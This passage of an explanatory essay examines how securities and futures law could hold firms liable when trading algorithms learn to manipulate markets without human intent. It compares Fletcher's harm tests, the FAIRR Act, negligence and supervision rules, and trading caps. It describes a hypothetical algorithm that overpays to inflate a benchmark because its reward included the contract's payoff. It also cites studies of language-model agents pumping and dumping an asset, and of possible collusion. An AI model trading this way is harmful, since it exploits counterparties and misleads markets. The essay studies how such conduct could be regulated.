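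In newer studies, language models make the trading decisions. *Your Agent Says Yes* (2026) found agents that launched an asset, promoted it and then sold their holdings, but the researchers had assigned them roles and built scaffolding for this pattern. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that prices settle less reliably at the level that balances supply and demand when language models trade than when people do, and *Machine Spirits* (2026) is about speculative bubbles. Neither measures manipulation. *Agentic Trading* (2026) calls unspoken collusion between such agents a plausible risk, which is not evidence that it happens.

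### From simulations to real markets

Learning algorithms already trade in real markets. The SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, as Dou (2025) notes, and *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) names several services where language-model agents manage real money. In June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about whether AI agents might herd or make correlated trades.

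No algorithm is publicly known to have learned to manipulate a real market by itself. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because such a case would be hard to recognize from trading records and the traders closest to it might be profiting. The simulations show that manipulation can be profitable and that some algorithms find it, but they can't show how common it is in real markets, where firms limit what their algorithms can do, exchanges look for suspicious patterns, and human competitors adapt. Shearer and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only one simple benchmark, and that others may be harder or easier to manipulate.

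A simulation also can't settle whether a court would call the behaviour manipulation. Rauterberg says only that a person who traded this way intentionally would plausibly have broken the law. Even without the question of intent, a regulator bringing a price manipulation claim would have to show that the price was artificial, which the CFTC failed to do against DRW. Researchers can show this easily in a simulation because they set the security's true value and can run the same market with and without the manipulator. Cornerstone Research's *A Contextual Approach to Benchmark Manipulation Claims* points out that in a real market, hedging and index funds' routine rebalancing often produce the same trading patterns as manipulation. A regulator would have a better case against the hand-written manipulator than the CFTC had against DRW, because the manipulator bid more than its own estimate of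 the security's value, while DRW believed it was bidding below value.

Spoofing charges could fail for a different reason if an algorithm profits from having its misleading orders filled. García Arenas found that the market maker sometimes does better if another trader accepts its large, misleading order, because the tilted order book then helps it reverse the trade quickly at a profit. The 2023 paper called this spoofing too, but the thesis reserves the word for cases in which the market maker would rather not have the order filled. US law similarly requires intent to cancel, so a court might find that an algorithm had not spoofed even though its large orders misled other traders.

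## Fletcher's harm-based test and other ways to impose liability

The rule Fletcher proposes in *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation* would base liability only on the harm an algorithm did to the market, regardless of whether anyone intended to cancel an order or move a price. Regulators would spend less time searching e-mails for evidence of intent and more time studying prices and losses.

Suppose that in the benchmark example, the firm has agreed to sell 1,000,000 shares to an acquirer at the day's average price, much like a deal that Rauterberg mentions. Nobody told the algorithm to manipulate anything, but it buys 40,000 shares and overpays by a total of $20,000. This raises the average price by five cents and costs the acquirer an extra $50,000, so the firm makes a net gain of $30,000.

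### From intent and harm to harm alone

The harm-based test first appeared in Fletcher's 2018 article on open-market manipulation, *Legitimate Yet Manipulative*. The SEC and CFTC then maintained that manipulative intent was enough to make a real trade unlawful. Fletcher objected that they had never explained how such trades hurt the market, and argued that liability should depend on both the trader's intent and the harm.

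One of Fletcher's examples is Amaranth Advisors, a hedge fund that traded natural gas. According to CAIA, an association for investment professionals, Amaranth accumulated gas futures in early 2006 and sold them in the last minutes of the final trading day. This pushed down the closing price, which benefited its swaps. It sold 99% of one holding in four minutes. The CFTC had incriminating text messages from the trader Brian Hunter, but Fletcher considers the trades wrong because they disrupted the market and exploited the people on the other side.

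Fletcher distinguishes two kinds of harm. Harm to efficiency means interfering with the market's ability to price an asset accurately. Possible signs are a dominant trader, sharp price swings, or an illiquid market, where few people are ready to trade. These signs justify further investigation or statistical analysis but do not prove manipulation by themselves. Harm to integrity means making the market unfair. Fletcher defines fairness as the absence of unjust wealth transfers. Traders still take risks, but none may create conditions that "improperly" reduce the other side's chance of success.

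Fletcher's 2018 test required regulators to prove harm in addition to intent, which made liability narrower but easier to defend before a judge like the one in the DRW case. Her 2021 test replaced intent with harm, which makes liability broader. The firm in the example would escape liability under the 2018 test but might be liable under the 2021 test.

A test based only on harm would also miss failed attempts, which current law punishes. Fletcher may not see this as a problem. According to CAIA, the 2018 article argued that cases against harmless failures waste resources and that the law has no reason to interfere with strategies that are sure to lose. But a manipulator who fails once can try again. Congress could address this by adding a harm-based offence while keeping the existing ban on attempts.

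### Large lawful trades

The main objection is that large lawful trades also move prices. The pension fund buying its million shares may dominate the last minutes of trading, and anyone who buys just after it will pay more. If that counted as harm, large investors would risk liability whenever they traded, and some would trade less, leaving the market less liquid.

Under the 2018 test, the fund is not liable because it has no manipulative intent. Fletcher gave up that answer in 2021, but can still reply that harm means more than a change in price. CAIA describes the concern as artificial prices, and because the fund really wants the shares, the price should rise in response. This reply is reasonable, but it would again require regulators to show that a price was artificial, as in the DRW case.

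Harm to efficiency would be hard to prove in the benchmark example, because the algorithm accounted for a tenth of the day's volume and moved the average by a twentieth of one percent. Harm to integrity is more promising, since the other party's trades cost the acquirer $50,000. But a court would have to decide whether the firm had "improperly" reduced the acquirer's chances. Intent could settle that question under the 2018 test, but without intent the court would need another way to decide it.

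One option is to ask whether the trades made sense without the contract. The algorithm paid fifty cents a share more than other buyers, which was worthwhile only because the contract's payout depended on the average. A court could establish this from the firm's trades and positions. The pension fund would pass this test because it wanted the shares for their own sake. The test would still produce mistakes, since traders in a hurry also overpay and hedging can look odd in isolation.

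*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that UK law, unlike US law, does not require market manipulation to be intentional. The UK's civil rules cover trades that give misleading signals or produce an artificial price, but a trader has a defence if it acted for legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice. This defence protects some large trades, though judging whether a reason is legitimate still requires some inquiry into motive. The paper also cites a warning that removing the intent requirement is not straightforward, especially in criminal law.

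Harm can also be hard to attribute to one firm. Fletcher wrote in 2018 that high-frequency programs can amplify someone else's manipulation by buying as prices rise and selling as they fall. Fletcher and Le add that algorithms may behave like a herd because they produce similar results from similar data or rely on one another's output. If an algorithm's purchases raise a price by one cent and other programs' reactions raise it by four more, a court has to decide whether the firm is responsible for one cent or five.

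### What regulators can learn from the code

Fletcher (2021) contrasts this approach with that of scholars and policymakers who see transparency as the ultimate way to make algorithms accountable. Fletcher warns against relying mainly on transparency, because even full disclosure could leave regulators without a case if the law requires scienter.

In their 2022 article, Fletcher and Le caution that source code is so complex that even simple mistakes can be hard to find, although access to it helps regulators test how a model responds to particular inputs. They still call access to source code a necessary part of oversight. They want regulators to check the data that firms use to train algorithms, and consider this pointless unless regulators can also see how the algorithm uses the data.

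In the benchmark example, an inspector who read the code before launch would have seen that the firm had included the contract's payoff in the algorithm's reward. The inspector could then have warned the firm that it was rewarding the algorithm for moving the average. But the inspector could not tell from the code whether the algorithm had learned to move the average. To find out, the inspector would have to run the algorithm in a simulated market or watch it trade.

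The CFTC tried to obtain this kind of access through Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT, which it proposed in 2015. The proposal would have required firms to keep their source code in a repository and made it easier for the government to inspect. Trading firms objected strongly because they regarded their code as a valuable secret. The CFTC revised the proposal in November 2016 but withdrew it in 2020. Fletcher and Le think the source-code clause arguably doomed the whole rule, and call the opposition to it a "knee-jerk reaction".

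Fletcher and Le would also hold a particular person ultimately responsible for each algorithm's failings, "without the need for deliberate misconduct". They hope traders would then "triple-check their work". FINRA's Rule 1220 already requires the designers and supervisors of stock-trading algorithms to register, so the responsible person could be one of them.

This would solve the problem of finding someone to hold responsible, but an algorithm can cause losses far beyond what one engineer could pay, and a firm might choose a junior employee to take the blame. It is also unclear what counts as a failing, because the algorithm in the example did what the firm had rewarded it for doing.

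### Liability for carelessness

A less drastic change would be to punish firms for negligence. But Yadav (2016) argues in *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* that automation causes problems for negligence and strict liability as well as for intent.

In a negligence case, a court has to compare what the firm did with what a reasonable firm would have done. That is difficult if even careful developers cannot predict what a learning algorithm will do. Strict liability removes the need for this comparison, but a firm can lose everything despite taking every sensible precaution, because one small error can cause enormous losses when a program sends thousands of orders in seconds.

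Strict liability also deters only if regulators notice the harm. If the firm in the example had to repay the acquirer's $50,000, its $30,000 profit would become a $20,000 loss. But if it had to pay less than 60% of the time, it would still profit on average. Removing the scienter requirement makes a case easier to win after regulators find it, but does not help them spot a five-cent error.

Senators Mark Warner and John Kennedy proposed a compromise in the *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2023), or FAIRR Act, which Rauterberg says his team's benchmark research partly inspired. Under the bill, anyone who deployed an AI model would automatically meet the state-of-mind requirements of federal securities law for whatever the model did, unless they had taken "reasonable steps" to prevent it. Those steps could include enforcing written policies. Rauterberg considers this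 essentially a negligence standard, or strict liability with a defence of reasonable caution. If it is strict liability with that defence, the firm would have to show that it had been careful, which would help the SEC because the firm knows much more about how it tested the algorithm.

In the benchmark example, the firm's liability would depend on what it did before and after launching the algorithm. Running the algorithm in a simulated market with the contract in its portfolio would probably have revealed the strategy. A firm that skipped this test, or never asked why the algorithm kept overpaying, would struggle to show that it took reasonable steps.

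The bill could make ordinary open-market trades look like manipulation. Section 9(a)(2) of the Exchange Act distinguishes manipulation from ordinary large trades by the trader's purpose. If the law treats that purpose as proved, a pension fund that uses AI to buy its million shares could appear to have committed the offence simply by raising the price. The fund would then have to rely on the reasonable-steps defence, even though some effect on the price was unavoidable. The objection to Fletcher's test applies here too. The provision is also not expressly limited to civil cases, so on a literal reading it could expose a merely careless firm to prosecution.

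The 2023 bill never became law, and AGORA's *FAIRR Act*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, lists it as defunct. Warner and Kennedy introduced a new *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2026) in the Senate on August 6, 2026. According to PRIA's *FAIRR Act*, a summary by a service that tracks legislation, this version would give the SEC 180 days to write rules on testing, monitoring, human oversight and limits on the use of AI. It would also clarify that using AI does not let firms avoid securities law. That clarification would not help the SEC prove intent where nobody had any, so in those cases the SEC would have to rely mainly on the new rules.

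The SEC can already bring some negligence cases under section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, which prohibits fraud in the offer or sale of securities. The Supreme Court held in *Aaron v. SEC* (1980) that paragraphs (2) and (3) do not require scienter. Paragraph (2) covers obtaining money or property through false or misleading statements, and the firm in the example made none. Paragraph (3) covers practices that operate as a fraud on the buyer. The SEC could argue that the firm carelessly sold the acquirer a million shares at a price its own algorithm had inflated, but it would have to persuade a court that real trades can amount to fraud without any false statement. If the firm had instead been buying the shares and its algorithm had pushed the average down, the victim would have been a seller, and paragraph (3) mentions only buyers.

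In derivatives markets, Scopino favours claims for failure to supervise. CFTC rules require registered firms to supervise their business diligently, and the agency can penalize poor supervision without proving manipulation, so it doesn't have to show intent or an artificial price. If the example involved futures instead of shares, the CFTC could ask who had tested the algorithm, who had watched its trades, and whether anyone had looked into the losses on them. But many firms that trade only their own money do not have to register. Regulation AT would have required some of them to do so, so its withdrawal also left a gap in the supervision rules.

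### Rules set in advance

Rauterberg expects AI to push regulators away from punishing individuals after the fact and towards rules that shape how everyone trades. Algorithms operate too quickly and on too large a scale for regulators to examine each case, but exchanges and brokers can stop harmful orders before they reach the market. Penalties for breaking such rules could be lighter than those for manipulation, because a breach would not imply dishonesty.

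Existing rules do this only to a limited extent. Rule 1220 ensures that certain people know securities law, but it does not specify what an algorithm may do. The CFTC's 2020 principles on electronic trading apply to exchanges rather than to the firms that trade on them. Exchanges must have rules against market disruptions, maintain risk controls, and notify the CFTC of significant disruptions. Commissioner Rostin Behnam dissented, and Fletcher and Le report the criticism that the principles mostly restate what exchanges already do. The principles would be unlikely to stop the algorithm in the example, because it sends ordinary orders and moves the average by five cents without disrupting anything.

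A more specific rule might cap a firm's share of trading while an exchange calculates a benchmark to which the firm has a large exposure. The regulator would need to prove only that the firm exceeded the cap. With a 5% cap and the same fifty-cent overpayment, the algorithm could buy about 19,000 shares instead of 40,000, and the profit would fall from $30,000 to about $15,500. The scheme would still be profitable, and a learning algorithm might well settle just below the limit. A cap low enough to make the scheme unprofitable could also restrict firms with good reasons to trade.

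Regulators could instead prohibit firms from including a benchmark-linked contract in the reward of an algorithm that trades in the underlying market. The algorithm would then not be rewarded for making losing trades that increase the contract's payoff. Checking compliance would require access to the code, which supports Fletcher and Le's view that regulators need such access. But the rule would not prevent the kind of order-book manipulation that Cartea and colleagues found could be profitable without an outside contract.

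Fletcher and Le also consider licensing algorithms before firms can use them, as the Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. Firms would have to explain what an algorithm does, set aside capital for its risks and plan for its failure. Licensing could steer developers towards safer designs, but it would be expensive. Changes to an approved algorithm would probably require another application, which is a particular problem for an algorithm that keeps learning.

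The table applies the main standards to the benchmark example. The careless firm did little testing. The careful firm tested and monitored its algorithm properly but still missed the problem.

| Standard | What the regulator must prove | Careless firm | Careful firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange Act, section 9(a)(2) | Purpose of inducing others to trade | Not liable | Not liable |
| Fletcher, 2018 | Intent and harm to the market | Not liable | Not liable |
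| Fletcher, 2021 | Harm to the market | Liable if harm is proved | Liable if harm is proved |
| Fletcher and Le | A failing of the algorithm | Responsible person liable | Responsible person liable |
| FAIRR Act, 2023 version | Prohibited conduct by the algorithm | Liable | Not liable if it took reasonable steps |
| Securities Act, section 17(a)(3) | Negligence and a practice that operates as a fraud on the buyer | Possibly liable | Not liable |
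| Failure to supervise (futures) | Inadequate supervision | Liable if registered | Not liable |
| Trading cap | Trading above the cap | Liable if above the cap | Liable if above the cap |

The careful firm is the hardest case because excusing it leaves the acquirer with the whole loss, while a heavy penalty would punish a firm that did everything a regulator could reasonably ask. A court could instead order the firm to pay its $30,000 profit to the acquirer, with no further penalty. The acquirer would still be $20,000 short, because that money went to traders who sold to the algorithm at inflated prices and did nothing wrong.
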